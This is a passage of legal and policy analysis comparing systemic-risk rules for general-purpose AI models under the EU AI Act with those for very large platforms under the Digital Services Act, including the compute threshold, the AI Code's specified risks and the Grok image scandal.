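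Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to capability, even for the models the threshold was meant to catch, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training. In December 2024, five months after Meta's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Meta's model and a third of the threshold. Models can also improve after training by using more computation on each question. Recital 111 covers only computation used before deployment, so this extra computation does not count towards the threshold.

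Large training runs are becoming cheaper and more common. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Many of them will be well behind the best models. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more unremarkable models while it misses efficient, capable ones. Raising it would exclude some of the unremarkable models, but it would also miss more of the capable ones.

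The definition behind the threshold has a different problem, which is that it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and these change every few months, but the Act does not specify the date for the comparison. If the date is today, Llama 3.1 405B no longer qualifies on its capabilities because newer models are far more capable, even though it can still help a fraudster as much as it could in 2024. If the date is the model's release, the model stays in the category permanently, and the category will come to include many models that are no longer advanced.

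Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". A model above the current computing threshold stays above it, however, because its training computation never shrinks, whereas a platform can leave the DSA's category after a year if it loses enough users. Article 52 lets a model's provider contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but reserves later reassessment for models that the Commission designated individually. Under this wording, a provider whose model has become ordinary may have to wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

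There is a case for a threshold that moves as the most advanced models improve. The first model with a new ability is the one whose dangers people understand least, and nobody has had time to prepare defences. Once many models have the ability, heavy duties on one of them achieve less, since a criminal can use another. This argument is persuasive for abilities that society learns to defend itself against, such as finding software flaws that companies can then repair. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, where an old model remains dangerous for as long as no good defence exists. For that kind of risk, a fixed level of dangerous ability would be a better test than a comparison with competitors.

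### Why a number may still be worth having

A fixed threshold for training computation still has advantages. A developer can calculate the computation from its plans before training a model, but can test the model's capabilities only afterwards. The threshold also treats companies with the same figures the same way. Benchmarks are easier to manipulate, because a developer could avoid regulation by training a model to do badly on them. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply, although this becomes less reliable as computing gets cheaper.

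The court cases on platforms support this defence up to a point. Zalando and the Commission argued for more than two years over how many people had seen certain web pages, so numbers do not always prevent disputes. But this dispute was about evidence, and a court could settle it. If the DSA's test had been whether Zalando was dangerous to society, the judges would have needed a theory of how an online clothes shop affects society.

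The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is reasonable as a first filter, though it would be indefensible as a final verdict on which models are dangerous. It is reasonable because the Act allows providers of harmless models above the threshold to seek a rebuttal and the Commission to designate dangerous models below it. Designation is less reliable than rebuttal, because a provider has every reason to seek a rebuttal, while the Commission has to find a model whose provider may prefer to stay unnoticed.

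### Proposals to change the AI Act's trigger

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published a set of studies by outside experts on how to classify models. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a "dual trigger" that would combine capability tests with safety benchmarks. Capability tests measure how well a model reasons or writes code, while safety benchmarks directly measure harmful behaviour, such as complying with requests for dangerous or illegal help. Vanschoren's main argument is that a model's risk does not always match its general capability. A model that falls short of the frontier on general tests may still be good at assisting a cyberattack, and a very capable one need not be high-risk.

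To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the more rigorous safety tests for models that reach a set capability level or that companies intend to use in high-risk fields. This is sensible, but it weakens the proposal where it is most needed, because a modest general-purpose model with an unexpected ability to cause harm might meet neither condition and so never undergo the tests that would reveal it.

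The tests are also uneven. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but warns that many are very narrow and that many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Fixed benchmarks can miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models and wants providers to monitor them after release. Safety benchmarks are therefore useful as evidence for an individual designation, but probably not yet strong enough to replace the computing presumption. The study presents Vanschoren's own view, not the Commission's.

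The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In February 2026 an internal Commission note made a review of the computing threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on a report by the news service MLex. By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. If these priorities hold, the Commission may revise the threshold before it develops the benchmarks meant to supplement it.

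### ChatGPT, where both triggers meet

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties apply by January 2027. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI does not publish how much compute it used to train its latest models, but it was almost certainly more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company therefore has duties under the DSA for the service and under the AI Act for the models it uses.

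It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must examine when it assesses the search engine's risks. In the Zalando judgment, however, the court held that the retailer's own sales were not part of an online platform, even though customers could hardly tell them from the merchants' sales. OpenAI could likewise argue that a conversation without a search is not a search engine. Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission could still ask how the chat function affects the risks of search, since both run on the same model and appear in the same window.

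The two classifications are independent. If OpenAI ran ChatGPT's search on a much smaller model, the DSA duties would remain because the service would still have its users. If it shut ChatGPT down and sold its largest model only to a few businesses, the AI Act duties would remain, though the DSA duties would eventually end.

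## What harms does each law look for?

The provider of a very large platform or a systemic-risk model has to decide which harms to look for. Article 34 of the DSA gives platforms four groups:

- illegal content that spreads through the service, such as child sexual abuse material, and illegal activities such as selling banned goods
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the right not to suffer discrimination
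- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors, or to people's physical and mental well-being

The articles of the AI Act contain no such list. The closest equivalent is the AI Code's four specified risks, which its drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe as follows:

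- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for example if a model makes it much easier for a novice to obtain a weapon
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

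The lists are hard to compare line by line because the DSA mostly sorts harms by what they damage (a right, an election, a child's health), while the AI Code sorts them by what a model might do. An engineered pathogen would harm public health, which is on the DSA's list, but a social network would have little reason to discuss one in its risk report. The lists overlap most on manipulation. Both would cover a chatbot built into a very large platform that talked people out of voting.

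Under the DSA, fundamental rights also limit what a platform may do about a risk. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), providers must pay particular attention to how their mitigation measures affect rights such as free expression. A platform could not, for example, delete every post about an election to remove the false ones.

### How the harm comes about

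Scam advertising is a typical DSA harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram that received billions of views in the EU. The harm grows as the platform's advertising system shows an advert to more people and as fake accounts post similar ones.

Help with a biological weapon is an example of what the AI Code calls "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. This kind of harm needs different remedies from scams on a platform. Meta can reduce scams by checking who its advertisers are and making fraud easier to report. A model's developer has to deal with the model's ability to help, by training it to refuse, restricting who can use it, or protecting it from theft.

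In practice the two kinds of harm overlap. The AI Code also lists a model's reach among the features that can make a risk systemic. Some of the scam adverts on Meta's services used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. In those cases a model probably made the fraud cheaper and more convincing, and a platform delivered it to the victims.

### Which risks are "specific to high-impact capabilities"?

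Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read this phrase, and how many everyday harms the Act covers depends on which one is used.

The strictest reading would cover only types of harm that the most advanced models alone can cause. Older models can already support cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, so very few risks would qualify. This reading would probably exclude some of the risks that the AI Code itself specifies, which is a good reason to reject it.

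On a more moderate reading, a risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models to count as systemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of shutting down a power grid with an older model's help and a 5% chance with the newest model's. The damage would be the same, but the risk is five times as high, so it counts as systemic. If the chance were 5% with either model, the risk would not count, however terrible the attack.

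The widest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if older models have it too, as they do with writing text. Under this reading, false statements and discrimination in a model's output could easily count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the widest reading, but conclude that current law requires a higher level of risk. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models, and Article 51 links them to benchmarks and training computation. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Their further point, that the AI Code defines capabilities narrowly, is weaker because the Code's list of relevant capabilities includes processing text and images as well as hacking and weapons, along with any capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental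 rights". Their conclusion still seems right, because the widest reading would make the word "specific" nearly pointless.

A harm can therefore be enormous and still fall outside the definition if older models cause it just as often. Hacker and colleagues want legislators to separate two decisions that the AI Act combines. Legislators would first define systemic risk by the harm, then decide which models the duties in Article 55 apply to, using criteria such as computation, capability, release date or company size. Legislators could then exempt small developers without implying that their models are harmless.

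### Does the DSA identify systemic risk better?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA covers a wider range of risks than the AI Act, because only the AI Act requires a risk to be linked to the most advanced models and to have a significant impact on the "Union market". They test both laws on three harms.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered, since Article 34 names non-discrimination | Counts in their view, though evidence that advanced models are more biased is mixed |
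| Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact | Covered if a very large platform builds the model into its service | Doubtful, because advanced models hallucinate less |
| Damage to the climate | Arguably covered, through its effects on health and rights | Counts in their view, because advanced models use disproportionately more energy |

They want to delete the market condition, which they think suits financial risk better than harm to dignity, democracy or the environment. But the condition excludes none of their own examples. Biased hiring software keeps employers from the best candidates and biased credit scoring denies people capital, so discrimination affects markets, as does climate damage. Hallucinations are the only doubtful case, and the doubt is about their link to advanced capabilities, not their effect on markets. A more advanced model may make fewer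 mistakes and still do more harm, because people trust it more and its mistakes are more convincing, but a provider could easily dispute that.

Palumbo argues that the two notions of systemic risk may differ very little in practice. The AI Act's definition, seemingly a closed list, includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything. The AI Code also specifies risks that the definition does not name. Palumbo accepts that risks spread differently through platforms and models, but points out that the resulting harm to society may be the same. A false story about a candidate can damage an election whether a recommender system spread it or a chatbot repeated it to individual voters.

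Palumbo's argument is persuasive about the interests the two laws protect, which largely overlap. It does not answer the problem of hallucinations, because Palumbo mainly treats high-impact capabilities as a reason why a model with few customers can still be dangerous. On the more plausible reading of Article 3(65), the reference to those capabilities also excludes harms that less capable models cause. Platforms have no equivalent exclusion and cannot leave a harm out of their assessments on the ground that smaller platforms cause it too.

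Hacker and colleagues are therefore right about everyday harms, at least in theory. But the DSA covers a model only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine, so it does not cover a dangerous model that a company sells privately to a few laboratories.

### Why the AI Code specifies so few risks

The AI Code's drafters divided risks into two tiers from the first draft. The third draft, of March 2025, changed the lower tier from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. Discrimination and privacy were outside the mandatory tier, although Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

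People who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the Spanish Presidency were angrier. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". They accused the drafters of confusing which models are in the category with which risks their providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it is in the category. They argued that the provider of any such model must assess every serious risk to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, as a platform must under the DSA.

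Hacker and colleagues propose much the same separation, but as a reform, while the negotiators claimed that it was already the law. Recital 110 supports the negotiators, since it lists harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy as possible systemic risks. But their letter quotes the later part of the definition, on negative effects, and leaves out the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The DSA has no such requirement, so the analogy with platforms fails on the point in dispute.

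The drafters relied on that requirement. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the safety chapter call it the core component of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Hacker and colleagues also mention the concern that a broader list would have made compliance costs harder for providers to predict. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant at a workshop on the draft wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on new AI products.

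The legal argument for a short list is fairly strong. The argument about innovation is a reason to change the law, but a poor guide to what it already requires. A separate argument for the short list is that equality and data protection law already address discrimination and privacy, while very little else in EU law requires an AI developer to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If assessors have limited time, they should probably spend much of it on dangers that nobody else is examining.

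### How fundamental rights can still enter

The final AI Code is a compromise. The word "optional" is gone, and a general identification step applies to risks beyond the four specified ones. Take a model that, when employers use it to sort job applications, tends to rank women below equally qualified men. A signatory would handle this risk as follows:

1. It lists the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The AI Code gives non-discrimination as an example, so the hiring bias belongs on the list.
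2. It analyses where each risk comes from and what it is like. Samwald and colleagues name discriminatory bias as a possible source, along with the number of people who use the model. They also ask whether a harm would spread quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse.
3. It decides which risks are systemic. All three conditions in the legal definition apply here, including the link to high-impact capabilities.
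4. It develops scenarios for each risk that remains, analyses the risk, and decides whether it is acceptable.

The company could easily exclude the hiring bias at step 3. If older models are about as biased, it can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A signatory cannot exclude cyberattacks this way, because they are one of the four specified risks, which count as identified from the start. Hacker and colleagues call this the Code's fundamental-rights gap. They doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination in practice, although the Code mentions it in several places.

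Some harms to rights can also count as harmful manipulation, because its definition mentions damage to democratic processes and exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity. The definition would cover a model that helps a campaign frighten members of one religion out of voting. The biased hiring model would not qualify, because nobody is using it to change what people believe or do.

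### Grok's images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Anyone could tag Grok's public account under a post, and it would reply with the altered picture. Many of the pictures showed women who had not consented, and some showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. X first warned users that it would punish anyone who made illegal content, and only later admitted to "lapses in safeguards".

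These images clearly fit the DSA's list. Child sexual abuse material is illegal content, and undressing women without their consent harms their rights and is a form of gender-based violence. It is less obvious that X had to assess the chatbot as well as the posts. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems", but the DSA does not define a related system. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argues that Grok may well be one. Users reach it through a tab on X and can post its pictures directly. xAI also acquired X in March 2025 with the stated aim of combining their data, models and staff. If Grok is a related system, X's duty to reduce the risk extends to Grok's own safeguards.

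Yaşar also sees a difficulty in that the DSA's drafters had in mind content that users post, rather than content that a platform's own software generates. This should not matter much here, because Article 34 expressly covers risks from the "design or functioning" of the service, and X's image generator is a feature of its service.

X could have found the problem itself. According to Vergnolle, it has produced three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. The reports dealt with the protection of minors mainly through age checks and access, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The DSA's broad categories were of little use because X had left Grok out of its assessment. In early December 2026 the Commission had still not reached a decision in its investigation.

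The AI Act fits the case less well, even if the models behind Grok are systemic-risk models. As Hacker and colleagues note, much less advanced image models can also undress people in photographs. xAI could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Grok was worse than an obscure app mostly because it was on X, where users could call it by tagging it and every result could find an audience. xAI's objection would fail on the widest reading of the definition, because the most advanced models also generate images.

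The AI Code gives child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, so it should have considered these images, but it could still have decided at the third step that they were not a systemic risk.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk management is presumed to be enough for a model embedded in a very large platform. There is an exception for significant risks that the DSA does not cover, which might apply to help with making a weapon but not to sexualised images. Read literally, the recital would let xAI point to X's duties under the DSA while X's reports left Grok out, and nobody would have assessed the risk.

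The presumption is better read as applying only if the platform has actually assessed the model. The recital is meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice, so it should not excuse them from work that nobody has done. A recital also cannot remove a duty that Article 55 imposes. Even on the generous reading, the presumption would help xAI very little, because xAI also offers Grok through an app and website separate from X and would still have to assess the same models for those uses.

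The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then banned the practice by adding a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not offer a system intended for this purpose, or a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output.

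The ban avoids most of the problems that the Grok case raises for the systemic-risk rules. It applies to tiny apps as well as to chatbots with millions of users, whether or not the provider's risk assessment mentions the danger. Nobody has to show that the harm is specific to advanced models. But legislators can ban only harms they have already recognised, and a great many people had suffered this one before the ban.

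Critics accept that the harm is serious but question how the EU responded. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own review procedure for adding prohibitions. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. That is a fair complaint about X, but the DSA's systemic-risk duties would not have applied to a small nudification app with its own website.

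The DSA remains necessary for images that the ban leaves out. For adults, the ban covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini falls outside it. X's first announced fix in January concerned edits that showed real people in revealing clothing, which suggests that such pictures were a large part of the scandal. Under the DSA, a platform must still assess what happens when thousands of these pictures spread. The DSA also applies to the services through which people find the banned tools. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

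## May companies decide what counts as a risk to society?

The DSA requires platforms to assess risks to "civic discourse", and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". Neither law explains these phrases, so companies have to interpret them, at least until the Commission or a court disagrees. Some critics consider this a practical nuisance, while others think it breaches the EU Treaties.

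### Why the missing definitions matter

A company that has to protect its users' privacy can consult decades of legislation and case law, but it has no such help with protecting civic discourse. Palumbo (2025) points out in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* that no EU law defines the term.

Suppose a false but lawful story about a candidate spreads on a social network a week before an election. The platform could delete it, show it to fewer people, label it or leave it alone. People who think democracy depends mainly on accurate information will want the platform to step in, while those who think it depends on open argument will tolerate some falsehoods. Article 34 does not settle this disagreement, and a risk assessor at the platform has no special authority to settle it. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, argues that treating such disputes as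 risk management hides a political conflict and favours people with the right technical expertise.

Article 34 does not mention disinformation, although the DSA's preamble does. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, disinformation came to count as a key systemic risk through years of discussion among officials, researchers and campaigners, who still disagree about how much it changes people's views. Groups with more money, expertise and contacts have more influence on such a consensus. Platforms have a further advantage because everyone else depends on their data.

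The companies have found the terms difficult too. In May 2023, a few months before the first assessments were due, providers of 11 of the 17 very large platforms met academics and campaigners to discuss how to assess systemic risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act*. The standard for mitigation is also vague. In *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?*, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, complains that the DSA never defines the three words in that title. It proposes a test from human rights law, under which a restriction must have a clear legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. This would give companies a method, but protecting civic discourse would surely count as a legitimate aim even if nobody had defined civic discourse.

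Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, is less worried. Marsh worked through real cases with outside researchers for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, and found that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual, and that they could still suggest plausible examples of systemic risk. This is believable, since people can recognise a clear case without a definition. The definition matters more in doubtful cases, and when the Commission wants to fine a company for misjudging one.

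The philosophers Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario see a deeper difficulty, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as a "convergence problem". Different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. For example, a computer scientist might measure how often a recommender system shows people views they already hold, a political scientist might survey users' trust in elections, and a lawyer might count wrongly deleted posts, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform.

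Financial regulators have a theory that limits this kind of disagreement. They know roughly what the financial system is, how one bank's failure spreads to others, and which figures to watch for warning signs. No comparable theory explains what it would mean for civic discourse to fail. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* notes that risks to democracy may also develop over decades. A company that assesses its risks every year could find no change each time and miss a long decline.

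### The constitutional objection

Palumbo argues that this vagueness makes the two laws constitutionally unsound. The full version of the argument, in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the EU Treaties, only the legislature, meaning the Parliament and the Council, may make political choices.
2. A choice is political if it requires someone to weigh conflicting interests with wide discretion, and courts have no objective criteria for checking the result.
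3. Deciding what threatens civic discourse, and whose rights to restrict in order to protect it, is a choice of this kind.
4. The DSA and the AI Act leave such decisions to companies and the Commission, with little guidance.
5. The two laws therefore delegate choices that the Treaties reserve to the legislature.

The general principle comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let private bodies run a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which courts could review strictly against objective criteria. In the *Short Selling* case (2014), the United Kingdom relied on *Meroni* to challenge an EU agency's emergency power to restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court rejected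 the challenge because the legislation set conditions precise enough for a court to review.

Similarly, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to let the Commission supplement or amend a law, but only in its "non-essential elements". In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled a decision that gave border guards at sea powers to seize ships, detain people and take them to a particular place. It held that powers to interfere so seriously with fundamental rights required political choices, which the legislature had to make itself.

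Palumbo applies this reasoning to lawful posts. A parliament has already prohibited illegal posts, but when a platform suppresses a lawful post as a systemic risk, the decision comes from the company's own risk assessment. Palumbo considers this interference serious enough to require a decision by the legislature, partly because its effects add up across many users. That is debatable, since demoting a post is far less drastic than detaining someone at sea, and the Court has not said how serious an interference must be to require such a decision.

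The legislature arguably authorised these restrictions, provided they are reasonable and proportionate. Palumbo finds those words too flexible, because the company also judges how serious the risk is and can justify a harsher measure by rating the risk as more serious.

Palumbo concludes that both regimes give companies and the Commission political discretion, and that "the delegation of political discretion is not compatible with EU constitutional law". The extent of that discretion depends on how companies and the Commission assess and mitigate risks in practice. Palumbo accepts that no Treaty provision expressly forbids delegating tasks to private actors, and that the EU's courts have never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation. The shorter article says only that the model "risks infringing" core principles of EU law. Palumbo would keep systemic risk management but have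 legislators make certain decisions themselves.

The argument is least convincing where it claims that the laws transfer political power to companies. The private bodies in *Meroni* received a public power they had not had before, whereas platforms could already delete lawful posts under their contracts with users, and did so long before the DSA. Palumbo answers that the limits on delegation still apply when the law obliges a company to use its discretion for public ends. This is a good answer if the platform deletes a post because it fears a fine, but a weaker one if it would have deleted the post anyway. The delegation objection is therefore stronger against the Commission, which previously had no power over lawful speech on these platforms.

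This objection is also stronger against the DSA than against the AI Act, as Palumbo partly concedes, because a model's provider does not moderate a public forum. But many people now use AI models to find information, much as they use search engines. A provider that trained its model to refuse questions about a lawful but sensitive subject would also restrict what they could learn.

### Does the DSA really give the Commission this power?

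In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, Husovec (2024) reads the DSA as a more limited form of risk management. On this reading, parliaments decide what people may say, and the Commission only carries out their decisions. If the Commission invented its own rules on content, it would take over the legislature's role and claim powers that the member states never gave the EU.

Husovec concludes that the Commission's demands must depend on whether the content is illegal. The Commission may demand targeted measures, such as removal, against illegal war propaganda. If the content is false but lawful, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, it may demand only measures that apply regardless of a post's content, such as slowing the spread of all viral posts or giving users more control over what they see. A restriction on flat-earthers would be unlawful even if it were proportionate, because the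 Commission has no authority to impose it.

If Husovec is right, much of the constitutional objection to the DSA disappears. Courts also usually prefer an interpretation that keeps a law within the Treaties, which favours Husovec's reading. Palumbo acknowledges that the EU's courts have never confirmed the broader reading, under which the Commission can require platforms to restrict lawful posts, and thinks it is too early to say which reading is correct. But Palumbo adds that even neutral measures can restrict expression. Platforms also remain free to suppress lawful posts on their own initiative, and they already report doing so to mitigate systemic risk.

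The Commission's formal cases have mostly stayed within the limit Husovec draws. In 2026, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, its preliminary findings against TikTok targeted infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, and it reached similar findings against Meta. These features affect users regardless of what the posts contain. The Commission has been less careful in its informal conduct. Early in the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups objected, and some of the Commission's staff reportedly did too.

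The Commission maintains that the DSA is "content agnostic" and gives the Commission no power to moderate posts. ADF International's *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025), from a legal campaign group opposed to the DSA, argues that platforms respond to pressure from the Commission even when the Commission deletes nothing itself. This is a fair criticism of Breton's intervention, but it doesn't show that the DSA authorised him to demand those removals.

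### Can anyone else correct the companies' choices?

The Commission's supervision is one safeguard, because it keeps companies from simply defining risk in a way that excludes a serious one. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes companies as filling in the details of the DSA under more or less tight control by the Commission. Supervision helps with the worry that companies will choose whatever suits their business, but it does not answer Palumbo's objection, because the Commission is not the legislature either.

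Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Judges can check whether the Commission had evidence, gave reasons and acted proportionately, but they would struggle to say how healthy civic discourse should be. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, explains that the DSA lets users contest almost any restriction, even the quiet demotion of a post. But such a complaint concerns one decision about one user, and users cannot easily use it to challenge the risk assessment behind the platform's general policy.

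Eder would instead let civil society refine the standards over time, in what he calls a "virtuous loop". Platforms publish their assessments, outside groups criticise them, and auditors and regulators press the platforms to respond in the next round. The Commission would organise this process but not set the substantive standards, because it is directly bound by freedom of expression. Some groups have already begun doing this. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch published Loi's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, which sets out a method for defining risks to democracy, and announced that it would use the method to judge the platforms' assessments.

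This could make the vague terms more concrete, and several years of published criticism would give courts more material to consider. But civil society groups are unelected, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* warns that they tend to over-represent professional elites and that platforms can fund or give access to the groups they find agreeable. The loop is therefore better suited to improving the evidence than to deciding whose idea of democracy should prevail.

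Husovec leaves it to parliaments to decide what counts as a risk to society, and they can use what they learn from the DSA to write better rules. In the 2026 ban on AI nudification tools, legislators made such a choice themselves by specifying which images are unacceptable. But they acted after a public scandal, and X's risk reports had never mentioned Grok.

### Does the AI Code's short list solve the problem?

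Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act turns uncertainty itself into a legal category. Legislators did not know what the most advanced models might do, so they called the unknown "systemic risk" and left others to work out the details. Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that protected small fish on scientific advice. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because it left behind a poorer genetic stock. The AI Act gives scientists much less to correct than the fishing rules did, since those rules at least contained a definite assumption.

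Carey goes too far in extending the criticism to the computing threshold and claiming that it offers companies no certainty. Developers can usually tell in advance whether they will exceed the threshold, although it does not specify which harms to look for.

The AI Code provides part of that answer by specifying four risks. Carey, writing about an earlier draft, feared that developers would use their expertise to narrow systemic risk to what they could measure, and that fundamental rights would suffer. The final text treats those rights somewhat better, but none of the four risks is primarily about them.

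Undefined values are much less of a problem for most of the risks on the list. A company doesn't need a theory of the good society to know that a nerve-gas attack is bad, and a court could use expert evidence to review whether a model makes one easier. Harmful manipulation is the exception, because if a campaign uses a model to write unusually effective messages, the model's provider may have to decide whether they distort voters' beliefs or merely persuade people. Platforms face much the same question about civic discourse.

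The Code's drafters chose these four risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk gave their list some support but did not dictate it. By Palumbo's standard, the legislature should have done this ranking of public goods.

Signatories also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a model could speed up vaccine research, but with a small chance of helping someone make a dangerous virus. People who agree about the harm could still reasonably disagree about what chance of it to accept in return for the vaccines. Under the AI Code, the company proposes how much risk to accept. In aviation, a public authority does this, and European guidance for large aircraft sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic system failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators could set similar limits for AI models, but only if tests could estimate such probabilities.

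## How good is the evidence for each kind of risk?

Tests of AI models show what a model can do under set conditions, sometimes before the public has used it, but they cannot yet produce a probability of failure like the one-in-a-billion figure used in aviation. On platforms, researchers can observe harmful content reaching millions of people, but they find it very hard to establish how it affected them.

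### Weighing severity against reach

In 2023 the Commission published a worked example of a risk assessment under Article 34. *Application of the Risk Management Framework to Russian disinformation campaigns*, which the research organisation Reset produced for the Commission, follows pro-Kremlin accounts through most of 2022. Its central idea is that the more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needs to become a systemic risk. The method has two steps:

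1. Analysts judge how severe the content is. They consider the context, the speaker's position and intent, what the content says and in what form, who sees it, and how likely harm is. Reset adapted these questions from the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on when states may restrict incitement to hatred.
2. They measure how far the content travels, using figures such as followers, views and reactions.

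By this logic, a state broadcaster that incites violence in wartime needs fewer viewers to count as a systemic risk than an obscure channel claiming that Europe will run out of gas.

Reset analysed more than 2,200 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and Telegram. About half were Kremlin-backed, meaning they belonged to Russian state media, government bodies or officials. These Kremlin-backed accounts had a combined audience of at least 220 million and received at least 19 billion views. Without the accounts blocked in the EU, the figures were 165 million and 16 billion. Reset concluded that the campaign was a systemic risk on all six platforms.

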